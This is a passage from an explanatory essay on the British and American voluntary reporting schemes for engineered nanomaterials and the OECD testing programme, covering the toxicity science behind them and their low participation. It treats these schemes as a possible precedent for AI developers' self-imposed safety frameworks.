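# Voluntary nanomaterial safety schemes as a precedent for AI self-regulation

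## What are engineered nanomaterials, and why was their safety hard to judge?

Under voluntary nanomaterial safety schemes, companies told a government how they handled a new class of very small materials, or made promises to the public about it, without being legally required to. Most schemes date from 2006 to 2010. Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. Industry bodies wrote codes of conduct around the same time. The schemes are a possible precedent for the safety rules that developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now write for themselves.

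An engineered nanomaterial is a material made on purpose with at least one dimension, or an internal structure, of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. Soot and sea spray also contain particles of this size, but they are excluded because nobody makes them on purpose. By the mid-2000s, ordinary shops sold products containing several engineered nanomaterials. Sunscreen makers used titanium dioxide particles a few tens of nanometres across, which block ultraviolet light without leaving a white film on the skin. Clothing firms put silver nanoparticles into socks to kill the bacteria that cause odour. Makers of tennis rackets and bicycle frames stiffened them with carbon nanotubes. These are hollow cylinders of carbon atoms, thousands of times thinner than a hair and sometimes long enough to see under an ordinary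 microscope.

The titanium dioxide in a sunscreen has the same chemical formula as the white pigment in house paint, and toxicologists had studied the pigment for decades. Regulators had to judge whether those results held for the smaller particles in the sunscreen.

### How size can change toxicity

The most direct effect of making particles smaller is to increase their surface area per gram. For a powder of spheres with diameter d and density ρ, this area is 6/(ρd). One gram of titanium dioxide, which has a density of about 4.2 grams per cubic centimetre, has a surface area of about 1.4 square metres when its particles are 1 micrometre (1,000 nanometres) across, roughly the area of a desktop. With particles of 10 nanometres, the same gram has about 143 square metres, roughly the floor area of a large apartment. This hundredfold reduction in diameter increases the surface area a hundredfold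 and the number of particles a millionfold, from about 450 billion to 450 quadrillion.

Solids react with their surroundings at the surface, so more surface allows more reactions. Smaller particles also have a larger share of their atoms at the surface. A layer 0.3 nanometres thick, about one atom deep, makes up less than 0.2% of the volume of the larger particle and about 17% of the smaller one. Surface atoms have fewer neighbours to bond with and tend to react more readily. In living tissue, these reactions can produce free radicals, short-lived molecules that damage cells. Some metal particles also release charged atoms (ions) that are themselves toxic.

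Small particles can also travel further into the body. The nose and throat catch most inhaled particles of 10 micrometres or more, while particles of a few tens of nanometres can settle in the air sacs deep in the lung. Animal experiments suggested that a small fraction could pass from there into the blood.

A particle's shape can itself make it harmful, as doctors knew from asbestos. The lung relies on macrophages, cells that swallow foreign particles and carry them away. A macrophage can swallow a short fibre, but not one much longer than itself. The long fibre stays in place, the macrophage leaks irritating substances, and the surrounding tissue becomes inflamed. Some carbon nanotubes are thin, as long as harmful asbestos fibres, and just as slow to dissolve.

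Small size alone does not make a nanomaterial dangerous. A coating can make its surface less reactive, and particles often clump into masses far larger than 100 nanometres. Toxicologists also distinguish hazard, which is the harm a material can do, from exposure, which is how much of it reaches people or the environment. Risk depends on both. A nanotube embedded in the resin of a tennis racket may be hazardous and still pose almost no risk to the player, but workers who handle the dry powder or later shred the racket may face a greater risk.

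### What experts had not settled

In 2003 the British government asked two national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to examine nanotechnology. The Royal Society published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), on 29 July 2004. The academies expected many benefits and thought that health and environmental concerns about nanoparticles applied to only a small part of the field. For that part, they saw an immediate need for research and recommended regulation to control exposure. They wanted factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until more was known. The report was still a point of reference five years later, when the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009) gathered experts' reflections on it.

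Funding for safety research was slow to arrive. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, put US federal spending on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology at $38.5 million for 2006, just under 4% of a development budget of $1.05 billion. The group wanted $100 million a year, which would still have been less than a tenth of the development budget.

Even researchers with funding lacked several things that toxicology normally takes for granted, beginning with an agreed definition. Most bodies used a range of about 1 to 100 nanometres, but real powders contain particles of many sizes, and the range alone does not specify how much of a powder must fall within it. If a powder holds equal numbers of 50 and 500 nanometre particles, half of its particles are within the range, but they make up only about 0.1% of its mass, because each larger particle weighs a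 thousand times as much. A firm could therefore in good faith answer either yes or no when asked whether it made nanomaterials. There were also disputes about whether clumps of small particles counted, and whether a material had to show some new property as well as small size. The European Commission did not recommend a definition for use across European law until October 2011, when it chose to count by number.

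There was also no agreed unit of dose. Toxicologists usually measure dose by mass, and workplace limits for dust are in milligrams per cubic metre of air. On the figures for titanium dioxide above, two animals that receive the same mass may receive surface areas that differ a hundredfold and particle numbers that differ a millionfold. In the early 1990s, Günter Oberdörster and colleagues at the University of Rochester exposed rats to titanium dioxide particles of about 20 and about 250 nanometres. At equal mass, the finer particles caused much more inflammation in the lungs, but when the researchers plotted inflammation against surface area, the results for both sizes fell roughly on one curve. Surface area looked like the better measure for particles of this kind, but number and length seemed to matter more for fibres, and the release of ions for silver. A safety limit in milligrams could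 therefore be far too lax for one material and needlessly strict for another.

Laboratories had few reference materials, which are well-described samples they can share to check their results against one another. Carbon nanotubes from two suppliers might differ in length, how tangled they were and how much metal was left over from production. When two laboratories disagreed about whether carbon nanotubes harmed cells, they might have tested different materials.

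The standard tests were developed for ordinary chemicals. A tester can dissolve a known amount of a soluble chemical in a fish tank and expect the concentration to stay fairly steady. Nanoparticles may clump and sink, so by the end of the test the fish may be swimming in nearly clean water above a layer of sediment. A result of "no effect" is then little evidence about the particles' toxicity. The octanol-water partition coefficient, a common measurement in chemical safety files, shows whether a substance dissolves more readily in fat or in water. It has no clear meaning for a particle that dissolves in neither.

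Exposure was perhaps the biggest unknown. Standard equipment for sampling workplace air collected dust and weighed it, but nanoparticles weigh almost nothing. Instruments that counted particles existed, but most could not distinguish engineered particles from those in forklift exhaust. Few companies had taken measurements, and those that had could not easily compare their results.

Studies of carbon nanotubes in 2008 show what a striking result could and could not establish under these conditions. In *Carbon nanotubes introduced into the abdominal cavity of mice show asbestos-like pathogenicity*, Poland, Duffin and Kinloch (2008), with colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere, reported a pilot study of multi-walled nanotubes, which consist of several cylinders one inside another. They compared long, fairly straight nanotubes with short or tangled ones, and both with long and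 short asbestos fibres. They injected small amounts into the abdomens of mice and examined the tissue over the following week. The abdomen, like the space around the lungs, is lined with mesothelium, the tissue in which mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to asbestos, begins.

The long nanotubes and long asbestos fibres caused immediate inflammation and then lesions, as the body tried to wall off material it could not remove. Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes* reported that short asbestos fibres and short or tangled nanotubes did not have these effects. This pattern supported the idea that the tubes' length and stiffness caused the damage, rather than the carbon itself. Makers might therefore be able to remove the hazard by producing shorter or more tangled tubes.

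The researchers did not follow the mice long enough for cancer to develop, and the lesions were an early and unspecific sign of asbestos-like harm. A Japanese group had reported actual mesotheliomas earlier in 2008, after injecting multi-walled nanotubes into mice, but it had used a cancer-prone strain and a much higher dose. Both groups injected the fibres into the abdomen, bypassing the lungs. Ken Donaldson, who led the Edinburgh research, called for more work on toxicity and workplace exposure, and Chemistry World's *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk* noted that nobody yet knew whether inhaling nanotubes at typical levels could harm workers. Manufacturers were by then producing thousands of tonnes of nanotubes a year worldwide. The studies had established a plausible hazard for one shape of one material, but could not provide a risk estimate because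 the exposure data were missing.

A risk science is immature when experts lack agreed definitions, test methods or thresholds for judging a risk. Good experiments are still possible in such a field, but their results are hard to turn into a rule that a regulator can apply to the next material.

### What testing would cost

One response would have been to test every nanomaterial on the market. *The impact of toxicity testing costs on nanomaterial Regulation* (Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar, 2009) estimated that testing all existing nanomaterials in the United States would cost between $249 million and $1.18 billion. The estimate combined the price of toxicity tests with data on 329 American nanotechnology firms, including their size and research and development spending. The low figure optimistically assumes that most of the materials are safe and need only simple screening, while the high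 figure assumes that every material needs long-term animal studies.

The time needed for testing was a bigger obstacle than the cost. The news site Nanowerk (2009) reported that thorough tests of existing nanomaterials could take as long as 53 years if firms spent a plausible share of their research budgets on hazard testing. New materials would also have needed testing in the meantime. The researchers favoured testing in tiers, with cheap screening for all materials and expensive studies only for those that gave cause for concern. This is close to the approach of REACH, the European Union's chemicals law.

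These figures are sensitive to their assumptions, and the high cost estimate is nearly five times the low one. They also depend on who pays. Choi and colleagues pointed out that American law left data collection and risk assessment to agencies that did not have the budget for them. Technology Law Source's *The impact of toxicity testing costs on nanomaterial regulation* (2009) tied this to John Stephenson's February 2009 testimony to Congress about the EPA's dependence on chemical companies. The agency needed data to decide whether a material called for regulation, but the firms that held the data had no general duty to hand them over.

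Making industry pay for testing raised the fear that the cost would crush the sector's many small firms. In *Getting serious about toxicity testing* (2009), a writer for the environmental law blog Legal Planet objected that nobody knew how testing would affect firms' finances, and that the picture of the struggling family business might mislead. One small-business owner had told the writer that they strongly supported testing requirements, because large, well-funded companies often passed their nanomaterial research down to smaller ones. One conversation is thin evidence about an industry, but the point about its structure is fair, since an estimate based on each firm's own research budget could miss a wealthy customer who could share the cost.

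### The OECD testing programme

Governments tried to share the work of testing nanomaterials through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly industrialised countries that had long kept the standard guidelines for testing chemicals. In 2006 the OECD set up a Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials, which brought together more than 100 experts from governments, international organisations, business, trade unions and environmental groups. The working party launched a testing programme in November 2007, expecting that regulators would learn much about other nanomaterials, and about the tests themselves, by studying a few materials closely.

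The OECD's *List of Manufactured Nanomaterials and List of Endpoints for Phase One* (2008) named 14 "representative" materials:

- fullerenes (hollow balls of 60 carbon atoms), single-walled and multi-walled carbon nanotubes, and carbon black;
- nanoparticles of silver and iron;
- titanium dioxide, aluminium oxide, cerium oxide, zinc oxide and silicon dioxide;
- polystyrene, dendrimers (branching synthetic molecules) and nanoclays.

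The working party chose its "representative" materials mainly from those on the market or close to it, and also considered production volume and how easily laboratories could obtain samples. It did not rank the materials by suspected danger. For each one, it wanted a dossier covering a common list of endpoints, which are the individual properties or effects that tests measure. The list included particle size, surface charge, dustiness, behaviour in soil and sewage, effects on organisms in water and soil, and toxicity in mammals. Some of the most serious effects, including chronic toxicity and harm to reproduction, were on the list only "if available".

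The programme was voluntary. Countries and industry groups sponsored particular materials, alone or in partnership, pooling expertise and paying for the tests. Each sponsor drew up a plan for its dossier and then supplied data on more than 50 basic endpoints. A second phase was to add tests where the sponsor thought them necessary. The working party called the first phase exploratory and promised that it would be "without any consequences for existing regulatory datasets". That assurance made it easier for companies to join, but it also meant that regulators could not count on the results in their decisions.

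The OECD's *List of Manufactured Nanomaterials and List of Endpoints for Phase One* (2010) dropped carbon black and polystyrene from the earlier list and added gold, which left 13 materials. Eleven dossiers came out in 2015, five years after the period of the voluntary schemes, and none covered iron or aluminium oxide. Governments that asked firms for safety data between 2006 and 2010 therefore did so before anyone had agreed what good data would look like.

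The programme produced a large volume of work. The OECD (2015) counted more than 780 studies, up to 111 endpoints and over 160 documents, 120 of them on titanium dioxide alone. Its officials concluded that the existing guidelines for chemicals were suitable for nanomaterials in most cases, and the head of its environment, health and safety division reassured the public that methods for judging their safety had improved.

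Hansen, Hjorth and colleagues (2017) reviewed the dossiers in *A Critical Analysis of the Environmental Dossiers from the OECD Sponsorship Programme* and disagreed. For every study on physical properties, behaviour in the environment and harm to wildlife, they recorded which guideline it followed, how reliable it was and how well it described the material. The fullest dossiers, on silver and on one form of titanium dioxide, covered 75 of 172 possible endpoints, although some of the 172, such as residues in food, hardly applied. One form of silicon dioxide had data on only two endpoints. Only 44% of the studies had one of the two highest scores on the reliability scale that European regulators use, and it was often unclear who had assigned the score.

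The gaps were in the areas where nanomaterials differ most from ordinary chemicals. Only a third of the wildlife studies on silver, and about a quarter of those on zinc oxide, described the particles as they were in the test water, where clumping could have changed them. Only 19% of the silver studies looked at the release of ions, the suspected main cause of silver's toxicity. For single-walled nanotubes and fullerenes, the laboratory that measured the material's properties did not always use the same sample as the laboratory that tested it on animals. Most contributors applied the ordinary guidelines without reporting how well they worked, so the lack of criticism could hardly be taken as approval. Some of the few who did comment were critical, and one team found that a standard test of how substances bind to soil could not be used on its titanium dioxide particles.

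Hansen and colleagues also noticed that the programme's purpose had shifted. It began as an effort to understand the hazards of these materials, but the declared aim of the finished dossiers was to evaluate the test methods. The dossiers carried a disclaimer that they were "not intended for use in the determination of risks". Even so, after a preliminary OECD finding in 2012, Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, stated publicly that there was no "nano effect" and argued that Europe needed no special legislation. Cefic belonged to the business committee that had sponsored three of the dossiers and contributed to nearly all the others.

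The critique covers only the environmental half of the dossiers. It omits the data on mammals and the guidance and workshops that the working party produced, so it cannot show that the whole effort failed. It does give good reason to doubt the claim that the programme had verified the existing tests. It proposes a follow-up with clear goals and direct funding for qualified laboratories, instead of relying on whatever sponsors chose to provide.

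### Kinds of voluntary programme

Because the safety of nanomaterials was hard to judge, it was hard to write a law requiring proof of it, and governments and companies turned to voluntary measures. The several kinds of measure differ in who sets the terms and who can see whether participants keep to them.

In a government-run voluntary programme, a public agency decides what it wants and invites firms to take part. It can publish how many firms join, but it cannot punish those that don't. An early American example is the EPA's 33/50 programme of 1991, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and later by half. The UK and US nanomaterial programmes worked the same way but asked mainly for information.

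An industry code of conduct is a published set of principles that organisations may adopt, usually with no penalty for breaking them. Companies or their associations normally write it, sometimes with outside groups. Responsible Care, which Canadian chemical producers began in 1985, is the best-known model in the chemical industry. A code can be ready quickly and can cover matters that the law does not, but those who write it often also judge whether it has been followed.

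In a negotiated agreement, a government and an industry set a target together, and the industry generally accepts it in the hope of avoiding a law. In 1998, for example, European car makers promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Such an agreement needs something that both sides can measure. Grams per kilometre worked well enough for cars, but nanomaterials had no equivalent measure.

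Any of these arrangements may have a regulatory backstop, a legal duty that a government prepares or threatens to impose if the voluntary measure fails. Without one, a firm can free ride, which means it benefits from the good reputation or delayed regulation that other firms' participation brings but contributes nothing itself.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have adopted a similar form of self-regulation. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and how it will respond. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the point at which a model could give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Developers wrote the first frameworks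 themselves, while researchers were still arguing about how to measure the dangers, so these frameworks are closer to an industry code than to a government programme. Nanomaterial makers likewise knew more about their products than any regulator did, at a time when nobody had agreed on the tests. Their voluntary schemes have since ended, so it is possible to count who took part and what they submitted.

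## What did the UK and US governments ask of firms, and what did they receive?

On 31 March 2006, Defra sent its proposal to more than 120 organisations for consultation, and it received 37 replies over the next 12 weeks. Fifteen came from companies and trade associations, eight from civil society groups and six from academics. Defra (2006) published a summary of the replies with the government's answers in August, and the scheme opened in September.

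Most respondents supported the plan. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering backed it in a joint reply, provided that it did not delay the research they had called for in 2004. Civil society groups thought it too relaxed and wanted the government to keep free nanomaterials out of the environment until it had a way to assess the risks. Some respondents asked for compulsory reporting from the start, so that the participants would be representative of the industry.

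Defra answered that it did not have enough evidence to justify legally requiring firms to report, though it promised to act quickly if the need for more controls became clear during the scheme's two years. This reasoning was somewhat circular, because the government was relying on voluntary reports, alongside publicly funded research, to supply the missing evidence. If few firms reported, ministers would have little more evidence than at the start.

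### What the UK scheme asked for

Defra had to choose its own definition of a nanomaterial. It asked about free engineered materials with at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres, twice the usual upper limit, because it accepted that unusual effects can occur above 100 nanometres. The definition included carbon nanotubes, which are extremely thin in two directions, but not thin films, which are thin in only one. "Free" meant not fixed inside a solid, so a liquid containing loose particles counted but a tennis racket reinforced with nanotubes did not.

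Defra set no minimum production volume and invited importers, users, universities and waste handlers to report as well as manufacturers. It wanted data on each material's physical and chemical properties, its toxicity to people and wildlife, its uses, the likely exposure and the precautions in place. One respondent had warned that the long form might put companies off, and had suggested a short core list with optional extras. Defra kept the long form but called it "indicative", so that companies could fill in as many fields as they liked. They could also state that they held certain data but did not want to disclose them.

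The scheme asked only for existing data. Several respondents had objected to animal tests, and Defra promised not to ask companies for new ones, although it thought the alternatives were not yet reliable enough to use alone. Defra therefore could not get animal data from a company that had never tested its material on animals, even if the company was willing to help.

To protect trade secrets, Defra would treat every submission as confidential unless the owner agreed otherwise. The public would see only quarterly updates in general terms.

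In 2007, Steffen Foss Hansen, who later led the critical review of the OECD dossiers, and Joel Tickner of the University of Massachusetts Lowell examined American voluntary environmental programmes from the previous 20 years. They found that the successful ones had offered clear incentives, required signed commitments and regular reports, and set a baseline for measuring progress, and that a threat of regulation also helped. In Nanowerk's *Implementing successful voluntary nanotechnology environmental programs appears to be a challenge* (2007), Hansen said that Defra had consulted widely but had no signed commitments and no way to ensure that the information was good. Hansen and Tickner wanted any voluntary scheme for nanomaterials to become mandatory within three years.

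### How many submissions Defra received

The UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme had received six submissions by April 2007, four from industry and two from academia, according to *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* by the lawyer Lynn Bergeson (2007). Defra expected more, and three arrived by the summer. The total was still nine in the fourth quarterly report, according to Bergeson (2007) in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*, and the next two reports recorded no new submissions.

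Defra tried to revive interest in the scheme, with no visible effect by May 2008. In July 2007 its Advisory Committee on Hazardous Substances had reviewed the scheme and recommended better guidance, which it thought would raise the number and quality of submissions. Bergeson (2008) reported in *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* that the department planned to issue new documents in February 2008, along with a letter reminding companies and researchers of the scheme's importance.

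Defra and the Technology Strategy Board, a government body that promoted innovation, then jointly funded a telephone survey, scheduled for May to August 2008. The survey aimed to find out more about what selected companies and researchers were doing with nanotechnology, according to Bergeson (2008) in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*. Defra also offered help with submissions, by telephone or site visit.

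Submissions increased slightly. Defra's seventh quarterly update, cited in the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), put the total at 11, nine from industry and two from academia. This is the usual figure for the close of the scheme, but a later count is higher. The British entry in the OECD's *Current Developments/ Activities on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials* (2009), which gathers national updates from a meeting that March, gives 13 submissions, 11 of them from industry. Four of the 11 therefore came after the May 2008 report. The offer of help may have caused the increase, although the September deadline could also explain it.

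The OECD's *Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011) gives a third figure. It draws on a questionnaire answered by governments that had run such surveys. British officials reported only eight respondents, possibly because some organisations made more than one submission.

The same document has the fullest official account of what followed from the telephone survey. British officials described the survey as a way to judge the scheme's success. Alongside this, they recommended that a voluntary scheme ask only for basic information and that reporting come in phases, with different requirements for research, pre-commercial work and commercial production. They also recommended that the government consider licensing facilities at the pre-commercial stage and assessing individual substances once they were on the market. The officials did not say how many eligible firms the callers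 had found or how many of these had chosen not to report, numbers that would have given the scheme the independent baseline it lacked.

### The comparison with 372 organisations

Commentators have usually measured the British response against a different number, the Department of Trade and Industry's estimate that 372 organisations in the UK were involved in micro- and nanomanufacturing. Nanowerk compared this with the nine submissions of 2007, which gives a participation rate of 2.4%. The final total of 13 submissions would give 3.5%.

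The comparison is unfair to the scheme because some of the 372 organisations may have had nothing to report. Micromanufacturing deals with features measured in micrometres, so a firm that made tiny mechanical sensors could be counted without handling any nanoparticles. Other firms may have worked only with films or with particles fixed in a solid, both of which Defra had excluded from the scheme. Nobody published the share of organisations that handled free nanomaterials, but if it were a quarter, for illustration, the 13 submissions would amount to 14% of 93 organisations.

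In the OECD questionnaire, British officials called their response rate "very low", a category that meant less than 20%. With eight respondents, this implies that they thought there were more than 40 potential ones. Participation was probably between 2% and 20%, which is poor even at the top of that range. More companies and trade associations had replied to the consultation than later sent in data.

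### What the British submissions contained

The OECD's tables show some of what Defra received. Two companies reported titanium dioxide for cosmetics, each in quantities of more than a tonne a year, and both had data on all five subjects in the tables, including toxicity to people and to wildlife. There was less data on other materials. All three companies that reported zinc oxide had data on its physical and chemical properties, but only one had data on toxicity to people and only one on toxicity to wildlife.

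Officials judged that they had received some useful data and could carry out some risk assessments, but that information on human health was largely missing. They blamed the low response on a complicated form and worries about confidentiality. They doubted that a voluntary survey could meet all of regulators' needs and were considering a compulsory one. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent advisory body, had already concluded in 2008 that reporting would have to be compulsory to be effective.

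British officials also claimed two results. They had concluded that cerium oxide did not pose a threat to health or the environment, and the submissions had enabled "a targeted risk management response" to carbon nanotubes entering the country. Both claims call for caution. Only four companies across all the countries surveyed reported cerium oxide, and the OECD's tables record wildlife toxicity data from just one of them. The tables list no British company working with nanotubes, although Britain stated that it had left no material out. Officials may have had other evidence, but eight respondents provided little basis for declaring a material safe.

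### The two parts of the US programme

The EPA took longer to prepare. It held its first public meeting on a voluntary programme in June 2005. That November, an advisory committee of outside experts proposed criteria for judging such a programme, including the participation rate, the amount and quality of the information, and the adequacy of firms' precautions. The agency then consulted scientists on which properties to ask about and published drafts for comment. The programme opened on 28 January 2008.

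The voluntary US scheme mattered because of a gap in American law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA before it makes or imports a "new" chemical, meaning one that is not on the agency's inventory. The EPA had decided that particle size alone did not make a chemical new. Titanium dioxide was on the inventory, so a company could start selling it as nanoparticles without notifying the agency. Carbon nanotubes and fullerenes counted as new chemicals and did require a notice, though some manufacturers had not understood this.

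The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008) is the notice that launched the US scheme. Under the Basic Program, manufacturers, importers, processors and users would send in what they already knew about each nanomaterial, or could reasonably find out. The subjects were much the same as in Defra's scheme. Participants did not have to develop new data. They could use a format other than the EPA's form, and could leave out anything that was unavailable or did not apply.

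The EPA set a target of six months for these reports. Several commenters had asked for a date because participants in voluntary programmes often put off sending anything. The agency also said it would consider the data from these six months when deciding whether to use its legal powers to demand information. This was a mild warning, well short of having rules ready to impose if the voluntary programme failed. Some commenters had asked the EPA to write compulsory rules at the same time, but it promised only to keep considering the idea.

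The In-Depth Program was meant to produce new data. One or more companies would sponsor a representative nanomaterial and agree a plan with the EPA. The plan could cover the material's toxicity, its behaviour in the environment, exposure to it and whether protective equipment worked. The EPA expected some tests to take longer than the programme's two years.

To recruit participants, EPA staff approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations through letters, telephone calls and meetings, and presented the programme at more than 30 events.

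### What the EPA received

By the six-month target, 16 companies and associations had reported 91 materials. By 8 December 2008, 29 participants had reported 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to report. Two of the 29 were trade associations, for carbon black and for synthetic silica, which leaves 27 companies. Even if all 27 were among the 150 companies the EPA approached, fewer than one in five of those approached had reported.

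One participant, Strem Chemicals, reported about half of the 123 materials. Strem sells specialist chemicals by catalogue, and the EPA's list of participants gives it 49 lines, from calcium oxide to "sugar-coated gold nanoparticles". Some lines cover several products, and together they come to 64 materials, or 52% of the 123. The percentage is approximate, because the materials on the EPA's list add up to only about 117. American officials later told the OECD that their data were "skewed" by 58 research materials from one company, presumably Strem, which would also be about half of the total. The other 28 participants reported about two materials each.

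The depth of the submissions varied just as much. The EPA's *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* lists a single 106-page file from Strem, or less than two pages per material. The silica association sent 618 pages and the carbon black association 414, each on one type of material. Silica and carbon black are old industrial products, and their makers had had decades to collect data. Page counts are a weak measure of quality, but they do show that a count of "materials reported" gives a catalogue entry the same weight as a full dossier.

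Most submissions described the material's physical and chemical properties, its actual or planned uses, the basic manufacturing process and the precautions in place. Very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Many of the materials existed only for research and development. Participants also marked much of the information as confidential, which limited what the EPA could publish.

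The lack of toxicity data may mean that companies withheld studies, or that they never did any. American officials leaned towards the second explanation. They told the OECD that companies did not generate such data, and that most firms based their precautions on "little, faulty or no data". If they were right, the Basic Program could not have filled the gap even if every company in the country had taken part, because the government asked only for what companies already had. The same applies to the British scheme.

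New data would have had to come from the In-Depth Program. One company had agreed to take part by the six-month mark, and four had by December: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. Their materials were carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle. The EPA had not yet started designing tests with them, so they had agreed to little more than discussing testing.

### How much of the market did the US programme cover?

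Unlike Defra, the EPA published a baseline. It used Nanowerk's database of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products kept by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

The programme's coverage depends on whether one counts nanomaterials or chemicals. The EPA treated the rutile crystal form of titanium dioxide as one chemical regardless of particle size, but it treated 10 and 20 nanometre versions as two nanomaterials. If ten firms each sold rutile in three sizes and one firm reported one size, the programme would have covered one of the 30 nanomaterials and the only chemical.

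The Nanowerk database had 2,084 entries. The EPA removed entries outside the programme's scope, along with nanotubes, fullerenes and other new chemicals. This left 1,332 nanomaterials made from 199 existing chemicals. In the Wilson Center's list of 606 products, the agency could identify 566 nanomaterials, made from 48 existing chemicals. After adding the programme's submissions and removing overlaps, it counted 234 existing chemicals.

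Many of these might exist only as laboratory samples, so the EPA also made a shorter list of chemicals that seemed to be in commercial use. A chemical qualified if Nanowerk listed at least five product forms of it, or if it appeared in at least one consumer product. With the commercial submissions added, the list had 91 chemicals. The programme had received reports on 28 of them, but the reports on 13 of those 28 concerned only research materials.

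| What is counted | Reported | Baseline | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials | 123 | more than 1,800 | under 7% |
| Nanomaterials, without Strem's 64 | 59 | more than 1,800 | about 3% |
| Existing chemicals made at the nanoscale | 34 | 234 | 15% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, any report | 28 | 91 | 31% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, reported as commercial | 15 | 91 | 16% |

Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), drew the figure of more than 1,800 from the EPA's analysis. The EPA's text doesn't give that total, but its counts of 1,332 and 566 add up to 1,898. The agency wrote that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had gone unreported, which is close to Denison's result. It also wrote that "nearly two-thirds" of the commercially relevant chemicals were missing, though by its own numbers the share was 63 of 91, or 69%.

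The most favorable figure, 31%, counts a chemical as covered if a single participant reported a single research sample of it. That may be enough to learn which substances exist in nanoscale form, but it is much less useful for judging safety, because information about one size or coating may reveal little about another. The low figures for nanomaterials are closer to what a risk assessor needs to know.

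The EPA acknowledged weaknesses in its baseline. Nanowerk did not verify suppliers' descriptions or separate research materials from commercial ones. The Wilson Center relied on manufacturers' claims, so it could include products with no nanomaterial and miss products whose makers did not disclose theirs. Both collections contained cosmetics and other goods outside the EPA's chemicals law, and the agency kept foreign suppliers in because their products might be imported. These choices tend to make the baseline too large and the programme's coverage look too low. Other gaps have the opposite effect, such as the Nanowerk database's omission of nanoclays and dendrimers. The EPA chose the threshold of five product forms and asked for comments on it.

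The table has two further problems. The chemical counts include only submissions received by 1 September 2008, when there were 106 materials from 21 participants, while the figure of 123 dates from December. Carbon nanotubes, of which the Nanowerk database had more than 400, are also missing from the baselines of 234 and 91 because they were legally new chemicals. The figures for chemicals therefore exclude the nanomaterial with the most worrying animal results of 2008.

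None of these baselines counts companies. As a rough comparison, the study of testing costs by Choi and colleagues used data on 329 American nanotechnology firms, and 27 companies would be 8% of that number. The EPA also could not tell whether each participant had reported everything it made.

### Was the US programme a success?

In January 2009 the EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful", mainly because in less than a year it had obtained considerable information that it would not otherwise have had. It now knew more about which nanomaterials were in development and how companies handled them. The submissions covered 12 of the 14 materials in the OECD's testing programme. They also helped the agency find several companies that should have filed legal notices for their nanotubes or fullerenes.

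Besides the gaps in coverage, the EPA noted that a number of submissions had no data on hazard or exposure, two of the main things it had asked for. It took the response to the In-Depth Program as a sign that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials", and said it would consider using its legal powers to obtain both information and tests.

EDF read the same document as an admission of failure. In a press release of 13 January 2009, *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety*, Denison said that the agency had "squandered precious time" on a programme that knowledgeable observers had expected to fall short. In *Nano Confessions*, a post on EDF's blog, he added that advisers had urged the EPA three years earlier to prepare compulsory rules as a backstop and to limit the programme's basic part to six months. He welcomed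 the EPA's candour about the gaps and thought that the agency had all but conceded that compulsory rules were needed.

Denison was not neutral, since he had sat on the advisory committee whose advice he accused the EPA of ignoring. He also first put the total number of nanomaterials at 1,600, and in his corrected post he counted 238 existing chemicals where the EPA counted 234. These errors hardly affect the argument, because the EPA and EDF agreed on nearly all the facts.

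The EPA judged the programme by comparing what it knew in December 2008 with the little it had known in January, so almost any submission counted as progress. EDF judged it by what a regulator would need to know to decide whether the materials were safe. The programme's own aims are a fairer test. It had some success with one aim, gathering existing data, although the coverage was patchy and half the materials came from one supplier. After a year it had achieved almost nothing on another, encouraging companies to develop new test data. The advisory committee had put participation first among its criteria, and the EPA itself wrote that it needed a higher participation rate.

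Official opinion became less favourable over time. In the OECD's questionnaire, American officials rated the response to their programme as "very low" and said this was because it was voluntary. They recommended requiring firms to submit information, though they still thought a voluntary scheme "a good first step". They counted 31 respondents, only two more than in December 2008. If the two counts are comparable, at least five of the seven companies that had promised to report never did so.

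The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Nanotechnology* (2010) that products might be reaching the market before the EPA had reviewed all the available information on their risks. The EPA's own Office of Inspector General, in *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011), described industry's participation in the voluntary programme as "minimal" and found that the EPA still lacked the exposure and toxicity data it needed to regulate nanomaterials effectively.

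### The missing final report

In its launch notice, the EPA promised a fuller evaluation about two years after the start, and in early 2009 it confirmed that this would come out in early 2010. The evaluation does not seem to have appeared. The American entry in the OECD document of December 2011, almost two years after the programme closed, still states that a final report "will be developed".

The EPA had postponed some of the most important questions to the final report. In the interim report, it gave the share of materials for which participants had sent each kind of data, but did not assess how complete or useful the data were. The agency had also intended to use the final report to refine its baseline and describe what it had learned from reviewing each submission as if it were a new chemical.

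## What became of the nanotechnology codes of conduct?

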